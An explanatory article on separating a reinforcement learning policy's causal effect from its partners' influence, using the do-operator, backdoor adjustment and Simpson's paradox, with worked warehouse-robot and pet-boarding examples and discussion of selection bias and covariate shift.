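# Using the do-operator and backdoor adjustment to separate a policy's causal effect from its partners in reinforcement learning evaluation

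## Policies, partners and the problem of a fair comparison

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and anyone with several candidate policies needs to know which works best. Comparing them is harder when the agent works with partners, whether programs or people, because the result depends on the partner as well as the policy. Past records may pair one policy mostly with partners that are easy to work with and another mostly with difficult ones.

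*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) uses the motivating example of a warehouse where several robots fetch packages and the operator controls only one of them, because the others run proprietary software. In invented records from such a warehouse, the controlled robot met its delivery target in 70 of 100 shifts under policy A and in 50 of 100 under policy B. But in 80 of the A shifts its partner was a new robot that runs smoothly, while in 80 of the B shifts it was an old one that often stalls in the aisle. Nobody can tell from the totals whether the twenty-point gap comes from the policies, the partners or both.

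### Episodes, returns and records

An episode is one complete run of a task, such as a shift or a match. At each step the agent observes something about its situation, acts, and receives a reward. The return of the episode is the sum of those rewards, usually discounted by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count less. The outcome of an episode, written y, can be its return or simply success or failure. For success or failure, the average outcome is a success rate, which keeps the arithmetic easy, but the same reasoning holds for average returns.

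An evaluator can find out how good a policy is either by setting the policy and running new trials, or by using a log of past episodes, which may have run under other policies. Logs are useful where trials are slow or dangerous. Zorzi and colleagues, for instance, pick the best of a set of candidate policies from a dataset collected beforehand, with no further interaction, while limiting the risk of undesirable behavior such as collisions.

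Somebody else chose the actions recorded in a log, and may have had reasons that also affect the result. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between seeing and doing, and illustrate the difference with a clinic. The physician gives the oldest fifth of the patients treatment 0 and everybody else treatment 1. Young patients recover and old ones do not, but the age limit for recovery is somewhat higher under treatment 0. With the difference between the treatments set at ten percentage points, 40% of all patients would recover if everyone received treatment 0, and 30% if everyone received treatment 1. In the clinic's records, however, treatment 1 looks better. Nobody on treatment 0 recovered, since all of them were too old to recover under either treatment, while 37.5% of those on treatment 1 did. An agent that learned from these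 records without the patients' ages would pick the worse treatment.

### Partners without prior coordination

In the warehouse, the partner takes the place of the patient's age. Research on agents that must work with strangers is called ad hoc teamwork. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as developing agents that can cooperate on the fly, without a shared protocol or joint training. Its standard example is drop-in soccer, a match between teams of people who may never have played together. The learner cannot agree on roles before kick-off or rewrite its teammates' policies, though its actions on the field may influence theirs. All the players share an objective, even if a striker also has a private bonus for goals. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the problem to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken and extends it to language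 models, which have to work out how to cooperate in ordinary written language.

In *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification*, Xing, Gu and colleagues (2023) say that designers commonly group partners into types because learning a separate policy for each partner is impractical when an agent will meet most of them only occasionally. A type is a hypothesis about how a partner chooses its actions. Before deployment, the designer trains a best response to each type, meaning the policy that earns the highest return with partners who behave that way. When the agent meets a stranger, it starts with a prior belief over the types, often uniform, and raises the probability of the types that best explain the stranger's actions so far. It plays the best response to the most likely type.

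Experts have written partner types by hand, and researchers have learned them from data or used reinforcement learning to train varied populations of partners. Mirsky and colleagues report that one group used programs that a large class of students had submitted for an assignment. According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), the variety has mostly been limited to teammates that have different styles of play but are otherwise alike, and that run on simple heuristics or on policies frozen after training.

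This all assumes that partners of one type share a best response. If the new and old warehouse robots both drive cautiously, and the same policy is best with either, then grouping them in one type is reasonable. But partners can share a best response and still differ a great deal in how easy they are to work with, and pooling their episodes under one type hides that difference. Xing and colleagues point out that in most earlier work, researchers trained best responses on pooled behavior without checking how often each partner had appeared under each policy. They call the resulting bias "type confounding".

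### Causal graphs

To say exactly what goes wrong, we can use a causal graph, which has a node for each variable and arrows between them that never form a loop. An arrow from X to Y means that X may directly influence Y. As Bareinboim and colleagues note, leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one, because it rules out a direct influence.

A path is any chain of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point. An open path carries statistical association, so knowing one variable helps predict the other, while a blocked path does not. Whether a path is open depends on the directions of its arrows and on which variables the analyst conditions on. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases where it has a given value, such as shifts with the old robot.

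A common cause leaves a path open between its effects. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes from Jeffrey, is a barometer. A drop in air pressure lowers the column of mercury and shortly afterwards brings a storm, so the column predicts the storm without influencing it. Conditioning on air pressure blocks the path, so among days with equal pressure, the reading doesn't help predict a storm.

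Conditioning on Z also blocks a chain, X → Z → Y, in which Z carries the influence of X to Y. This is usually a mistake, since it removes part of the effect one wants to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) stresses that a chain and a common cause can produce identical data, so the decision to condition on Z has to rest on causal knowledge from outside the dataset.

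A collider is a common effect of two variables, such as Z in X → Z ← Y. It blocks the path between them unless one conditions on the collider or on something it influences. Suppose a shift succeeds exactly when the policy is good or the partner is reliable. Policy and partner might be unrelated over all shifts. Among the successful shifts, however, an unreliable partner implies a good policy, so an analyst who kept only the successes would find a relation created by the selection.

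The causal graph for the warehouse has three arrows. The policy and the partner each influence the outcome, and the partner also influences the policy if, for example, the shift supervisor tends to switch to policy B when the old robot is on duty. Xing and colleagues draw the same graph, but in their case the partner influences the policy because the agent adjusts its policy to its current teammate during training. Either way, the partner is a confounder, a common cause of the policy used and the outcome. Two paths then connect policy and outcome. The direct arrow represents the policy's effect. The other path, policy ← partner → outcome, is called a backdoor path because it begins with an arrow into the policy, and it stays open until one conditions on the partner.

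### Setting a variable instead of observing it

p(y | x) is the probability of y among cases in which someone observed x. Causal inference adds the do-operator, and p(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone sets the variable to x from outside. On the graph, this means deleting every arrow into the variable and leaving all other arrows unchanged.

In the barometer example, the probability of a storm given a low column is high because a low column is evidence of low air pressure. If someone instead lowers the column by drawing mercury out of the tube, this removes the arrow from air pressure to column, and the reading no longer carries information about the weather. So p(storm | do(low column)) equals p(storm), the ordinary frequency of storms, which may be far below p(storm | low column).

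The same operation applies to policies. Bareinboim and colleagues define do(π) as replacing whatever rule has been choosing the actions with the policy π, while leaving every other mechanism in the environment unchanged. Xing and colleagues treat the entire policy as one node of the graph, so do(π) cuts the arrow from partner to policy. In the warehouse, the supervisor no longer chooses the policy, and the robot runs policy A on every shift, whichever partner is on duty.

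Schulte and Poupart (2024) show in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that observational and interventional probabilities agree when one conditions on all the direct causes of the variable being intervened on. They conclude that an agent learning from its own trials has little need for causal methods, because it observes what its actions depended on. Their example is an athlete deciding whether to shoot. Her health affects both the decision and the chance of a goal, and she knows how healthy she is, but a coach who learns from watching her may not.

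This is consistent with Xing and colleagues' claim that confounding arises in training, when the agent is acting for itself. Schulte and Poupart's result requires conditioning on the causes of the action. An agent that pools its experience by partner type no longer conditions on one of those causes, the partner's identity, so it is in the same position as the coach.

### Averages over groups

The law of total probability connects a total with the groups that make it up. If the groups do not overlap and together cover every case, the overall probability is the average of the probabilities within the groups, each weighted by that group's share of the cases. For the success rate of a policy π over partners n, it reads

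p(y | π) = Σₙ p(y | π, n) · p(n | π).

Here is the invented warehouse log again, broken down by partner.

| | New robot | Old robot | All shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 64 of 80 (80%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Policy B | 18 of 20 (90%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

For policy A the law gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.70, and for policy B it gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.50. Policy B scores twenty points lower overall, even though it scores ten points higher with each partner.

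Simpson's paradox occurs when dividing a population into subpopulations makes an association between two variables appear, disappear or reverse. It involves no mathematical contradiction, because the totals for the two options being compared can weight the subpopulations differently.

In the statistician Edward Simpson's 1951 example, reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treatment was associated with a higher recovery rate among both men (61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). The association vanished when the two groups were combined, with 50% of both treated and untreated patients recovering. Xing and colleagues introduce type confounding with an example set in a pet-boarding shop, where the association reverses completely instead of vanishing.

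### The observed value and the causal value

Comparing policies involves two quantities, both defined for partners of a given type θ. The first is the observed value, p(y | π, θ), which is the average outcome in the episodes in which the policy happened to be in use. For the warehouse, it is 70% for policy A and 50% for policy B. The observed value is the right number for describing how the A shifts went, and for predicting the next A shift if the supervisor goes on choosing as before.

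The causal value, p(y | do(π), θ), is the average outcome if the policy were imposed regardless of the partner. An operator who is about to install one policy permanently needs this value, because the supervisor's habits will no longer decide which partners go with which policy. No one in the warehouse ever ran a trial that imposed policies this way. But Xing and colleagues prove that, if their graph is right and the partner is the only confounder, the causal value can be calculated from how well the policy does with each partner and how common each partner is within the type.

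## How adjustment for the partner identifies the causal value of a policy

Xing and colleagues derive the causal value from a graph with four nodes: the partner n, its type θ, the policy π and the outcome y. The graph has the same three arrows as the warehouse graph (partner → policy, partner → outcome and policy → outcome) and a fourth between partner and type, whose direction does not affect the result. In their proof, the fourth arrow runs from partner to type because the agent forms its types from the partners it meets. It should run from type to partner if the type comes first, for instance when a model line determines which individual robots turn up.

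The missing arrows matter more. No arrow runs from type to outcome, so any association between the two must pass through the partner. There is also no arrow from policy to partner, and the graph contains no other common cause of policy and outcome.

### A policy as a variable

A whole policy can be a single node, even though it is a rule for choosing actions and not an event, because a node can stand for anything that takes different values in different episodes. Each row of an evaluation log is a triple (n, π, y) that records the partner, the policy and the outcome of one episode. One row of the warehouse log might be (old robot, policy B, target missed). The policy varies from row to row and may vary with the partner, whether a supervisor assigns the policies or an agent adjusts its own in training.

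When the policy is a single node, the arrow from policy to outcome represents everything that happens during the episode, which here is the robot's whole shift. Individual steps, such as seeing a blocked aisle, waiting for it to clear, and driving on, don't have their own nodes.

### What do(π) sets

The intervention do(π) imposes a whole policy π on the agent. Bareinboim and colleagues treat forcing a single action, do(x), as a special case of this and call it an atomic intervention. On a graph that shows individual actions, both interventions delete all the arrows into the action, but do(π) then adds new arrows from the variables π takes as input. The agent therefore still reacts to its situation, but by the rule π instead of the old one.

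One of their examples, a two-stage treatment, shows how much this can matter. A patient's initial condition is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the treatment succeeds exactly when the second-stage action differs from that condition. Forcing either action on everybody succeeds half the time, while a policy that chooses the opposite of the initial condition succeeds every time. Forcing one action at a time and averaging over all patients would not reveal this.

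Imposing policy A in the warehouse therefore stops the partner from influencing the choice of policy, but the partner still influences the robot's individual moves. For example, the robot may wait at a junction when the old robot stalls and drive on when the new robot passes.

### The derivation

To calculate p(y | do(π), θ) from a log, an evaluator must rewrite it in terms of quantities that the log contains. When this is possible, the causal value is identifiable. Bareinboim and colleagues define identifiability to mean that any two models that fit the graph and generate the same observational data also give the same causal value.

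The rewriting uses the do-calculus, a set of three rules developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each rule allows one kind of change to an expression if certain variables are unconnected in a suitably altered graph. Xing and colleagues don't name the rules in their proof, but each causal step applies one of them.

It starts with the law of total probability:

p(y | do(π), θ) = Σₙ p(y | do(π), θ, n) · p(n | do(π), θ).

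This is the same averaging over groups as before, applied to the imagined episodes in which someone imposes π. It involves no causal assumption. On the right, the success rate with a given partner and the share of episodes with that partner both still contain a do.

**The success rate with a given partner.** Pearl's Rule 2, the exchange of action and observation, covers this expression. To apply it, delete the arrows that leave the policy. This removes the policy's own effect, so that any remaining association with the outcome must come through a backdoor path. The graph has just one, policy ← partner → outcome, and conditioning on n blocks it. Imposing π and observing π therefore come to the same thing once the partner is fixed:

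p(y | do(π), θ, n) = p(y | π, θ, n).

Schulte and Poupart illustrate this with a numerical example about an athlete. Half of all players are healthy, and so are half of all goalkeepers. A player close to the goal shoots only if she is healthy, and she scores only if she is healthy and the goalkeeper is not. A coach who watches these players sees half their shots go in. If the coach instead ordered players to shoot without knowing their health, only a quarter of the shots would go in, because half of the players would be unhealthy. Among players known to be healthy, half the shots go in whether the players choose to shoot or are ordered to.

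The type can now go as well. Rule 1 allows one to drop an observation that is unconnected with the outcome given everything else in the condition. Every path from type to outcome passes through the partner, either directly (θ ← n → y) or by way of the policy (θ ← n → π → y), and conditioning on n blocks both. So

p(y | π, θ, n) = p(y | π, n).

If each partner belongs to exactly one type, this is obvious even without a graph, since naming the partner already settles the type.

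**The share of episodes with that partner.** Here the do disappears altogether, by Rule 3, which covers the deletion of actions. Imposing π cuts the arrow from partner to policy. The only path left between them is policy → outcome ← partner, in which the outcome is a collider. Nobody is conditioning on the outcome in this expression, so the path is blocked, and imposing π carries no information about the partner:

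p(n | do(π), θ) = p(n | θ).

In the warehouse log, the new robot was on duty in 80 of the 100 shifts with policy A, but in 100 of all 200 shifts. Observing that a shift used policy A therefore raises the probability that the new robot was on duty from 50% to 80%. If policy A were installed on every shift, that probability would stay at 50%, because the duty roster would not change.

Xing and colleagues word this step differently and make a slip. They look for a path from the policy to the type, although the expression concerns the policy and the partner. The path they name, π → y ← θ, needs an arrow from type to outcome, which they had ruled out a few lines earlier to drop θ. The arrow may come from their account of deployment, in which the type and the policy together determine the outcome. The theorem does not depend on this arrow, since the path through the partner gives the same conclusion.

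Rule 3 allows cutting the arrows into the policy only if the policy does not influence any variable being conditioned on, which here is the partner's type. This holds if someone labels the partners beforehand. It may fail if the agent infers the type from the partner's behavior during the episode, because that behavior may be partly a reaction to the policy.

Putting the pieces together gives Theorem 4.1 of Xing and colleagues:

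p(y | do(π), θ) = Σₙ p(y | π, n) · p(n | θ).

This is backdoor adjustment with the partner as the confounder. It averages the policy's success rates with each partner, weighting each rate by how common that partner is within the type. The observed value averages the same rates, but with the weights p(n | π, θ), which differ from policy to policy. In the warehouse, where each robot was on duty in half of all shifts, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 for policy A and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65 for policy B, so the operator should install policy B.

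A shorter proof uses the definition of an intervention that Schulte and Poupart work with. A causal graph lets one write the joint probability of all the variables as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

p(n, θ, π, y) = p(n) · p(θ | n) · p(π | n) · p(y | π, n).

Imposing a policy means deleting the factor p(π | n), which describes how the policy came to be chosen, and leaving the others alone. Summing what remains over the partners, and dividing by p(θ) to restrict attention to one type, gives

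Σₙ [p(n) · p(θ | n) / p(θ)] · p(y | π, n).

The bracketed expression equals p(n | θ) by Bayes' rule, so we get the theorem again. If the arrow runs from type to partner, the product begins with p(θ) · p(n | θ) instead, and the result is the same.

### The pet-boarding shop

Xing and colleagues illustrate the problem with Alice, who looks after pets while their owners are away. Most of the animals are new to her, so each stay is a case of ad hoc teamwork. She has two policies and counts a stay as a success if the customer gives positive feedback. The table uses Xing and colleagues' counts for stays with pets of the type "cat", where the partner is either a kitten or an adult cat.

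| | Kittens | Adult cats | All cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy π₁ | 75 of 250 (30%) | 525 of 750 (70%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Policy π₂ | 300 of 750 (40%) | 200 of 250 (80%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

The observed values are 0.6 for π₁ and 0.5 for π₂, and on that basis Alice chooses π₁ for future cats. To get the causal values, she needs the share of kittens among all cats. There were 250 + 750 = 1,000 kittens in 2,000 stays, so each age group gets a weight of one half:

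- π₁: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.5
- π₂: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

Adjusting for the partner reverses the ranking of the two policies. Policy π₁ looked better before adjustment because three quarters of the cats that received it were adults, which are easier to please under either policy.

It seems possible to estimate p(n | θ) from a finished log, although Xing and colleagues describe it as "not directly accessible" on the grounds that partner and policy are not independent. Alice can count her kittens across both policies, even if she split them unevenly. She cannot learn from the log whether next year's cats will have the same ages. If she expects nine of every ten cats to be kittens, she should use weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the causal values become 0.34 and 0.44.

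Policy π₂ is ten points better for both age groups, so it stays ten points ahead with these weights or any others. More generally, if all partners of a type share a best response, as the type-based approach assumes, that response has the highest average under any weights, as long as every policy gets the same ones. An evaluator who only wants to find the best response can therefore use a rough estimate of p(n | θ). The exact weights matter for predicting how well that response will do and for ranking the policies below it.

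### From success rates to expected returns

The theorem of Xing and colleagues is about p(y* | do(π), θ), the probability that the cumulative reward y reaches its optimal value y*. Evaluators in reinforcement learning more often want the expected return.

The formula carries over, because the proof uses nothing about the outcome except its place in the graph. It therefore holds for the probability of any particular return r. Multiplying by r and summing over all possible returns gives

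E[y | do(π), θ] = Σᵣ r · Σₙ p(y = r | π, n) · p(n | θ) = Σₙ E[y | π, n] · p(n | θ).

The second equality only changes the order of the two sums. For continuous returns, an integral over r replaces the sum over r. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a more general version for sequences of actions, where the states observed along the way take the place of the partner.

The probability of reaching the highest possible return and the expected return can rank policies differently, even when there is only one partner and no confounding. Suppose the highest possible return is 10. Policy C reaches it in 30% of episodes and otherwise earns nothing, while policy D reaches it in 20% and otherwise earns 5. Policy C reaches the maximum more often, but its expected return is 3, against 6 for policy D. So an evaluator has to choose which outcome to measure before adjusting for anything.

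### What has to be true

Xing and colleagues assume in a footnote that the partner is the only confounder and that it is fully accessible. Statisticians call this combination unconfoundedness. The derivation also requires a partner that the policy does not affect, and records of every policy with every partner.

**The log records the partner.** Without n in the log, nobody can compute p(y | π, n). How finely to record the partner is a matter of judgment. In the pet shop, the "partner" is an age group, and Xing and colleagues define a teammate instance by specific properties such as age. Recording age is enough if nothing else about the cat affected both Alice's choice of policy and the result. If she also tended to use π₂ for shy kittens, and shy kittens are harder to please, then a backdoor path stays open among kittens, and her 40% underestimates how well π₂ would do with kittens in general.

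**Adjusting for the partner alone assumes that the partner is the only confounder.** Suppose the warehouse supervisor prefers policy A on quiet days, when any robot is more likely to meet its target. Then adjusting for the partner leaves open another backdoor path, policy ← traffic → outcome. Closing it requires recording the traffic and adjusting for both variables, by averaging over combinations of partner and traffic.

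The assumption requires that no backdoor path from the policy to the outcome remain open after adjusting for the partner, so the policy can have other causes. For example, a supervisor can sometimes pick a policy by tossing a coin without biasing the estimate, because the coin has no other influence on deliveries. Bareinboim and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which an unrecorded factor influences both a patient's second treatment and an intermediate condition. Adjusting for the patient's initial condition is enough there because the intermediate condition has no effect on the outcome.

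An evaluator cannot confirm the assumption of unconfoundedness from a log alone. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models of a shop's inventory that produce identical records, with an average profit of 0.1 a day under the manager's own stocking decisions. Unrecorded operating errors affect the manager's decisions in both models, but they affect the profit only in the first. A new stocking policy that depends only on the current inventory would earn 0.82 a day in the first model and 0.1 in the second, and no amount of data from the manager's period would be enough to tell which model is correct. The evaluator therefore has to justify unconfoundedness from knowledge of how the policies were chosen, and the justification is strongest when someone chose them at random.

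**The policy does not change the partner.** Replacing p(n | do(π), θ) with p(n | θ) requires this assumption. It would fail in the pet shop if owners of kittens stopped coming once Alice used π₁ for every cat, because the mix of partners would then depend on the policy. It can also fail within an episode, when a partner learns from or adapts to the agent. If n describes the partner's behavior after such a change, part of the policy's effect runs through n, and adjustment removes that part along with the bias, so n should describe the partner as it was before the policy began to act.

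**Every policy has met every partner.** This overlap condition is needed because the formula contains p(y | π, n) for every partner n that occurs within the type, and that probability is undefined if the log has no episode of π with n. Schulte and Poupart's athlete example shows that the condition can fail even when the records are complete. To work out what would happen if every player close to the goal had to shoot, the coach needs the scoring rate of unhealthy players. They never shoot, so recording every player's health would not provide that rate. The coach would have to assume a rate or order some of them to shoot.

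## When the observed average misjudges a policy

Alice chose the worse policy for her cats because she compared observed values. Theorem 4.2 of Xing and colleagues writes the observed value in the same form as the causal value:

p(y | π, θ) = Σₙ p(y | π, n) · p(n | π, θ).

The observed average differs from the backdoor adjustment only in its weights. It weights each partner by its share of the episodes that used π, while the adjustment uses the partner's share of all episodes within the type, p(n | θ).

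### The bias as a covariance

Subtracting the causal value from the observed value gives the bias:

bias(π) = Σₙ p(y | π, n) · [p(n | π, θ) − p(n | θ)].

Bayes' rule connects the two sets of weights:

p(n | π, θ) = p(n | θ) · p(π | n, θ) / p(π | θ).

The numerator p(π | n, θ) is the propensity, the probability that an episode with partner n uses policy π. Dividing it by p(π | θ), the policy's share of all episodes within the type, gives a relative propensity, λ(n). A partner with λ(n) = 1.5 met the policy one and a half times as often as the policy's overall share would predict. Substituting this into the bias gives

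bias(π) = Σₙ p(n | θ) · p(y | π, n) · [λ(n) − 1].

The average of λ(n) over partners drawn from p(n | θ) is exactly 1, because averaging the propensities over all partners gives p(π | θ). And since a covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, we get

bias(π) = Cov[p(y | π, n), λ(n)].

The observed average is too high when the policy mostly met partners it does well with, and too low when it mostly met partners it does badly with.

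Alice used π₁ for a quarter of the kittens, three quarters of the adult cats and half of all cats, so its relative propensity is 0.5 for kittens and 1.5 for adults. Its success rates are 0.3 and 0.7. With kittens and adults equally common, the covariance is

0.5 × (0.3 − 0.5) × (0.5 − 1) + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5) × (1.5 − 1) = 0.1,

which is the gap between the observed value of 0.6 and the causal value of 0.5. For π₂ the relative propensities trade places, but adults are still the easier cats, so the covariance is −0.1.

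The two errors have opposite signs because, when a log contains only two policies, a partner who met one of them unusually often must have met the other unusually rarely. If the same partners are easy under both policies, this unevenness raises one policy's observed average and lowers the other's, so the errors add up in the comparison. *Estimating Average Treatment Effects* (Athey, Imbens and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula for the total error in a comparison of two treatments. The error is the covariance between the propensity of the first treatment and a weighted average of the two outcome rates, divided by p(1 − p), where p is the first treatment's share of all cases. For the pet shop this is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2, enough to turn a ten-point deficit for π₁ into a ten-point lead.

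### When there is no bias, and why more data do not help

The covariance is nonzero only if both the use of the policy and the outcome under it vary with the partner. If Alice had used π₁ for half the kittens and half the adults, every λ(n) would be 1 and the observed value would be correct, however hard kittens are to please. The observed value would also be correct if kittens and adults were equally easy to please under π₁, whichever of them she had used it for. More generally, Athey and colleagues point out that a variable associated only with the treatment, or only with the outcome, does not bias the comparison.

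These two conditions guarantee a bias when there are two partners, but with three or more the deviations can cancel. Suppose a policy succeeds 20%, 50% and 80% of the time with three equally common partners, and a supervisor used it twice as often with the middle partner as with either of the others. The observed weights are then 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 instead of 1/3 each, but both give an average of 50%. An evaluator who finds that partners are unevenly spread therefore has a reason to adjust, but does not yet know whether the observed value is wrong, or in which direction.

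The covariance doesn't depend on the sample size, so more data of the same kind doesn't reduce the bias. Xing and colleagues explain this using the graph, where the arrow from partner to policy remains however many episodes accumulate. The observed value of π₁ has a standard error of about 0.015 with 1,000 stays and would have a standard error of about 0.0015 with 100,000, but in both cases the estimate centers on 0.6 while the causal value is 0.5. If Alice had imposed π₁ on 25 cats picked at random, her estimate would have had a typical error of 0.1, about the same as the error she gets from 1,000 stays. A different kind of data would help her, such as a record of each cat's age or results from a period in which she picks the policy by tossing a coin.

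### When a ranking can reverse

A bias in the values does not always put the policies in the wrong order. Suppose policy B does better than policy A with every partner. The observed value of each policy is a weighted average of its success rates, so it lies somewhere between the policy's rate with its hardest partner and its rate with its easiest. This leads to a simple test:

maxₙ p(y | A, n) > minₙ p(y | B, n).

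If the inequality holds, A looks better than B when nearly all of A's episodes are with its easiest partner and nearly all of B's are with its hardest. If the inequality fails, A's observed value cannot exceed B's. In the pet shop, π₁ succeeds with 70% of adult cats and π₂ with 40% of kittens, so a reversal was possible.

*Viewing Simpson's Paradox* (Wijayatunga, 2018) derives this condition for two groups and applies it to the dispute over graduate admissions at Berkeley. Men had a higher admission rate overall, but within departments there was a slight bias in favor of women, who tended to apply to the more competitive departments. If the lowest departmental admission rate for women had been above the highest one for men, no pattern of applications could have given men the higher overall rate.

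The inequality shows only that a reversal is possible. To see how uneven the records must be to cause one, suppose there are two partners, B's success rate is d higher than A's with each of them, and both policies' success rates are g higher with the easy partner. Then A has the higher observed average whenever its share of episodes with the easy partner exceeds B's share by more than d/g. For the cats, this threshold is 0.1 / 0.4, or 25 percentage points. The actual difference was 50 points, since adults made up 75% of the stays under π₁ and 25% of those under π₂. In the warehouse, the threshold is 0.1 / 0.5, or 20 points, and the actual difference was 60 points.

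A large true advantage is thus harder to reverse than a small one, and partners who differ a lot make reversal easier. Assigning partners unevenly can also exaggerate a real advantage. If Alice had given π₂ to most of the adults and π₁ to most of the kittens, in the same proportions, she would have observed success rates of 70% and 40%. She would have picked the right policy but thought its lead was three times as large as it is.

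### How partners become unevenly spread

Xing and colleagues mention curiosity-based exploration and offline replay buffers among the causes. Curiosity-based exploration rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, so it may try its newest policies mostly with partners it has rarely met. A replay buffer stores past episodes for the agent to learn from again. These episodes come from successive versions of its policy, and if new partners joined halfway through training, the early versions never met them.

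The same thing happens when people pick a policy to suit the partner. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a doctor whose choice of treatment depends partly on the patient's chart and partly on unrecorded clinical intuition. If whatever the doctor noticed also affects recovery, the standard methods for evaluating a policy from old records give biased results. Bareinboim and colleagues give a similar example from driving, in which the deceleration of the car in front influences both a human driver's actions and the distance between the two cars.

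The records can be more misleading when the person choosing the policy is skilled. A warehouse supervisor who knows that policy B copes better with awkward partners will save it for them, which lowers B's success rate. An evaluator who sees that an expert reserved a policy for hard cases should therefore expect its observed value to be too low.

### Episodes kept because of their outcome

Even when nobody matches policies to partners, the observed average can be wrong because of which episodes the log contains. Suppose the warehouse assigns policies by coin toss, and each policy runs for 100 shifts with each robot. Policy A succeeds in 80 shifts with the new robot and 30 with the old one, and policy B succeeds in 90 and 40. Because there is no confounding, the observed success rates over all these shifts equal the causal values, 55% for A and 65% for B.

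Now suppose engineers were still tuning policy A and deleted half of its failed shifts from the log, treating them as test runs. Policy A now has 80 successes and 10 failures with the new robot, a rate of 89%, and 30 successes and 35 failures with the old robot, a rate of 46%. Adjusting for the partner with the correct weights of one half gives 67.5% for policy A and 65% for policy B, so the worse policy scores higher even after the adjustment.

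*Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) gives a formula for this kind of error. The average over the recorded cases differs from the average over all cases by the covariance between being recorded and the outcome, divided by the fraction recorded. For policy A with the old robot, the error is 0.105 / 0.65, or about 16 percentage points, the difference between 46% and 30%. The bias from uneven partners has the same form, but here the covariance is over individual episodes. This error remains when the partner is held fixed, so adjusting for the partner cannot remove it.

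If the engineers had deleted half of the failures under both policies, the odds of success would have doubled for every combination of policy and robot. Policy B would still have had the higher success rate with each robot, but both adjusted values would have been more than ten points too high. Correcting such a log requires information about the missing shifts, such as how many were deleted for each combination of policy and robot.

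Survey researchers have studied this kind of selection because people who answer a poll may vote differently from people who don't. According to *Six Statistical Senses* (2022), an estimate of Trump's vote share from 2.3 million responses, about 1% of eligible US voters, could be no better than one from a random sample of about 400 people who all answer truthfully. By the paper's formula, a correlation of about 0.005 between responding and voting for him is enough to cause this. If the correlation and the fraction sampled stay fixed, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size, as *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) shows for close races. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng named this the "Big Data Paradox" because a larger sample makes the analyst more confident in a wrong answer.

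### A different mix of partners after deployment

A policy can also do worse than expected because it meets different partners in use than in training. Xing and colleagues call this difference between training and test data covariate shift, and distinguish it from type confounding, which arises within the training data alone. Confounding would bias the comparison even if the partners in use were exactly like those in training.

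The pet shop has both problems if, as in the earlier example, nine out of ten future cats are kittens.

| | Observed value | Causal value, past mix of cats | Causal value, future mix of cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy π₁ | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Policy π₂ | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Confounding explains the difference between the first two columns, and the shift explains the difference between the last two. The shift lowers both policies' figures by 0.16 because kittens are harder to please by the same amount under either policy.

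*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) analyzes shift for contextual bandits, one-step problems where the agent sees a context and then acts. If only the frequencies of the contexts change between the data and deployment, the best action in each context stays the same. The remaining difficulty is statistical, since contexts common after deployment may be rare in the data.

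This result assumes that the agent can act differently in each context, but an operator may have to install one policy for a whole type of partner. Suppose policy A succeeds in 80% of shifts with the new robot and 30% with the old, while a steadier policy E succeeds in 60% and 50%. Policy A is better if the new robot works more than half the shifts, and E is better if it works fewer. Each ranking is causally correct for its own mix of partners. The assumption that partners of one type share a best response rules out such reversals at the top of the ranking, but it would be false here.

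A more serious shift occurs when the outcome changes for a given context and action, as it would if the manufacturer updated the old robot's software. The success rates in the log would then be out of date, and no choice of weights could correct them. Liao and colleagues show that combining several datasets can sometimes provide information that no single one contains. In one of their cases, the first dataset has the right outcome rates given a side variable that the action does not affect, and the second has the right frequencies of that variable. In the partner example, one warehouse could supply the success rates with each robot, and another could supply the share of shifts that each robot works.

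### Learning from one's own experience

Schulte and Poupart argue that this confounding should not arise when an agent learns online, from its own interaction with the environment. Their argument relies on a condition they call observation-equivalence, under which the policy that generated the data and the policy being learned take the same observations as input. An online agent meets this condition because it has access to the observations it acted on. Its observations then include every cause of its recorded actions, apart from random choices that affect nothing else. By the result about direct causes, conditioning on those observations makes observational and interventional probabilities equal.

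The argument covers agents that sometimes act at random to explore. Schulte and Poupart extend it to replay buffers, since all the policies that filled the buffer used the same kinds of observations. Offline learning can also meet the condition. For example, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned from records of games played by experts, and both the experts and the program could see the whole board.

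Bareinboim gives the example of a gambler who may not realize that his choices depend on how drunk he is, so his own experience could be confounded. Schulte and Poupart reply that a computer program is unlikely to have this problem, because its interface defines its inputs and therefore the possible causes of its outputs. The reply is convincing for a learner with access to the program that acted, but less so for someone who receives only a log of the results.

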